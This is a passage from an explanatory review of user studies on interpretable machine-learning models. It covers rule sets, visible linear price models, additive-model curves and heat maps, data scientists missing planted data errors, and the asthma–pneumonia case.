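Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested one form of explanation, a short set of rules, and varied its parts. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Some rule sets had more lines or more items in each line's output. Others defined new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, or repeated the same conditions in more lines.

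Each addition changed the average time for a correct answer by the following number of seconds:

| Addition | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---:|---:|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, even though the names made the rules shorter. Designs that save space by defining new variables, such as additive models of projections, may therefore also slow readers down. The concepts in a bird classifier may be easier, because people already know what a grey back is.

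None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The times therefore come only from people who could already read such rules. Even these people took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes.

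### Using a visible model to estimate prices

A person who can compute a model's prediction may still not know when to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model computes the price, in thousands of dollars, as 350 × bathrooms + square feet − 260.

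Participants saw a model with either two or eight inputs, with its weights visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Another 252 people estimated the prices without a model.

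People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people given an eight-input model whose weights were hidden. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of $50,000, so there may be a smaller difference. On ordinary apartments, every group with a model did better than the group without one, but would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

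The last apartment was chosen so that the two-input model would overprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at 1,516,000 dollars. The model adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't. The published statistics imply an average difference of about 37,000 dollars, or 2% of the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, found the same pattern, with a difference of about 4%.

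Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they heard of the model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again led to smaller corrections among people who saw no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who did. These results fit the suspected explanation and suggest two simple remedies, though the warning named the problem, so the fourth experiment doesn't show whether people could find it alone.

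The researchers designed the test case by reading the model. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and worked out where the model would fail, which would have been much harder with a black box. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers find a flaw in advance, though they slightly hindered participants who were estimating prices. The participants were laypeople who received a flat payment, and professional valuers might react quite differently to three bathrooms.

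### Reading curves and heat maps

These experiments used rules, trees and linear formulas. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a small test of how well people read the heat maps of additive models with pair terms.

The paper proposes an alternative that gives each input several curves, with a simple condition on the other inputs that determines which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The equivalent model with pair terms spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps.

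In an online study, 25 people answered two questions about how changing the hour would change the prediction, once using the conditional curves and once using the heat maps. They got 27 of 50 answers right (54%) with the curves and 17 (34%) with the heat maps. Nearly all of the difference came from the 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert, who got 17 answers right with the curves and 8 with the heat maps. The other 12 people got 10 right with the curves and 9 with the heat maps.

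The result is weak evidence for the new design, because all participants saw the curves first, after practising on a simpler model, and had no such practice with heat maps. It is somewhat better evidence against assuming that experts can read heat maps. *FINCH* (2025) reports a similar problem with a different display of interactions in black-box models. All its participants had extensive machine-learning experience and all struggled with the display, though three eventually felt that they understood it.

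Conditional curves are somewhat less accurate than pair terms. On the bicycle data, the typical error was 100 rentals for a plain additive model, 62 with conditional curves and 55 with pair terms. Dividing the data more finely reduces the error, but each further level of conditions can double the number of curves. According to the paper, readers can no longer answer such questions at a glance when one input has eight curves.

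Koike (2026) argues that the pair terms in models such as explainable boosting machines are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against domain knowledge. *BAM* simplifies the heat maps by making each pair term a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting models had accuracy comparable to that of plain additive models and approached that of models with ordinary pair terms.

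### Data scientists and planted errors

Professionals who build models have more training than online volunteers, and finding errors is part of their job. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model from the InterpretML package, and five had boosted trees with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to assign each input a share of a prediction.

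The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. The predicted chance of a high income then jumped at exactly 38. They also split one employer category into three with different names, entered education twice in different forms, and grouped working hours into arbitrary ranges.

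Each question directed participants to the relevant input, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. Even so, only four people noticed the problem with age, and one noticed the duplicate employers. Across all four planted flaws, participants succeeded 11 times out of 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One user of the additive model said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

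A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and models. Half saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion or oppose using it. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment.

People with the additive model read values off the displays more accurately than people with SHAP, and reported less mental effort. The two groups had different underlying models, so the study compared two specific combinations of model and display, not readable models and explanations in general. Few people in either group understood what the plots showed. Only 1.9% accurately described the vertical axis of the plots for single inputs, and another 7.5% were partly right. For the additive model, this axis shows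 how much the input adds to the score, but many participants thought it showed the prediction itself.

Participants with more machine-learning experience, and those who read the displays more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. Training might therefore help, although these correlations were exploratory. The survey took about 44 minutes, and participants did not have to deal with the consequences of deploying the model. People might examine a model more carefully if they had built it or had to defend it to a customer. Still, several of the researchers had helped to create InterpretML and had little reason to make its users look careless. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and laypeople misused or over-trusted such tools.

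### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known success of a readable model comes from medicine, where the readers had specialist knowledge and a strong reason to look for errors. In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced rules, one of which was that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

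*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, for illustration, that asthma doubles the risk of death from 10% to 20% without intensive care, and that intensive care cuts it to 5%. The records would then show a 5% death rate for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. A model that reproduced these figures would be accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the treatment that made their risk low.

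The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but they had presumably learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have corrected them for asthma, but had no way to tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data and fitted an additive model with 46 curves and ten pair terms. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. In the 1990s, a neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model was roughly as accurate as the network.

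The new model also contained the asthma effect, but as a separate term that an expert could edit. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to a score of −2.2, which means a risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5, the predicted risk falls to 6%. Deleting the asthma term raises it back to 10%, and changing the term to +0.5 raises it to 15%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged. The data contain few people with asthma who went without intensive care, so they can't show which correction is right, and a doctor has to supply the value. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same treatment effect, which would remain after the asthma term was deleted.

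Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unedited version suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

The asthma term shows that experts can recognise and repair a harmful pattern in an additive model, but it is poor evidence that they would have found the pattern, since the researchers had known about it for two decades. Other terms are better evidence that experts can find such problems. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s rules had not covered chest pain. An odd curve for heart rate led the team to discover that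 the data contained no values between 40 and 120, because someone had stored every normal heart rate as 0.

Nobody knows how many harmful patterns the readers missed. They noticed the ones that contradicted medical knowledge, but would have been less likely to notice an error in the expected direction. The study also had no comparison group that examined a black box with the best available tools. Anyone who thought to switch the asthma input on and off in a neural network and compare the predictions would probably have found the same effect. The additive model had the advantage of showing the effect in a list of 56 terms, where readers could see it without thinking to ask about asthma.

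### Equally accurate models with different curves

The Rashomon effect also applies to the curves of additive models. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms for fitting additive models and found that equally accurate models can have different or even contradictory curves. Models that used only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups, so the model that is quickest to read may also be the most misleading. Chang and colleagues considered tree-based additive models the most trustworthy.

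Correlated inputs are one source of disagreement, because an effect can move from one input's curve to another's. Suppose that every apartment in a dataset has exactly two more rooms than bedrooms. The formulas

$$100\times\text{bedrooms}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 200\times\text{bedrooms}-100\times\text{rooms}+200$$

then give the same price for every apartment, but in the second one an additional room seems to make an apartment cheaper. Real correlations are weaker and leave less freedom, but the eight-input model in the price experiments did have a negative weight on the total number of rooms, for this reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that some participants might have taken it for a mistake.

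Small features of a curve can be just as hard to interpret. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and health insurance at retirement might explain the jump at 67, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They add that overfitting or correlation with other inputs could also cause the jumps. A smooth spline model fitted to the same data has no such jumps, but it is less accurate.

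Caruana and colleagues drew error bars around their curves by refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the patients. These bars show how much a curve depends on which patients were in the data, but not how much it depends on the choice of algorithm, since every refit uses the same one.
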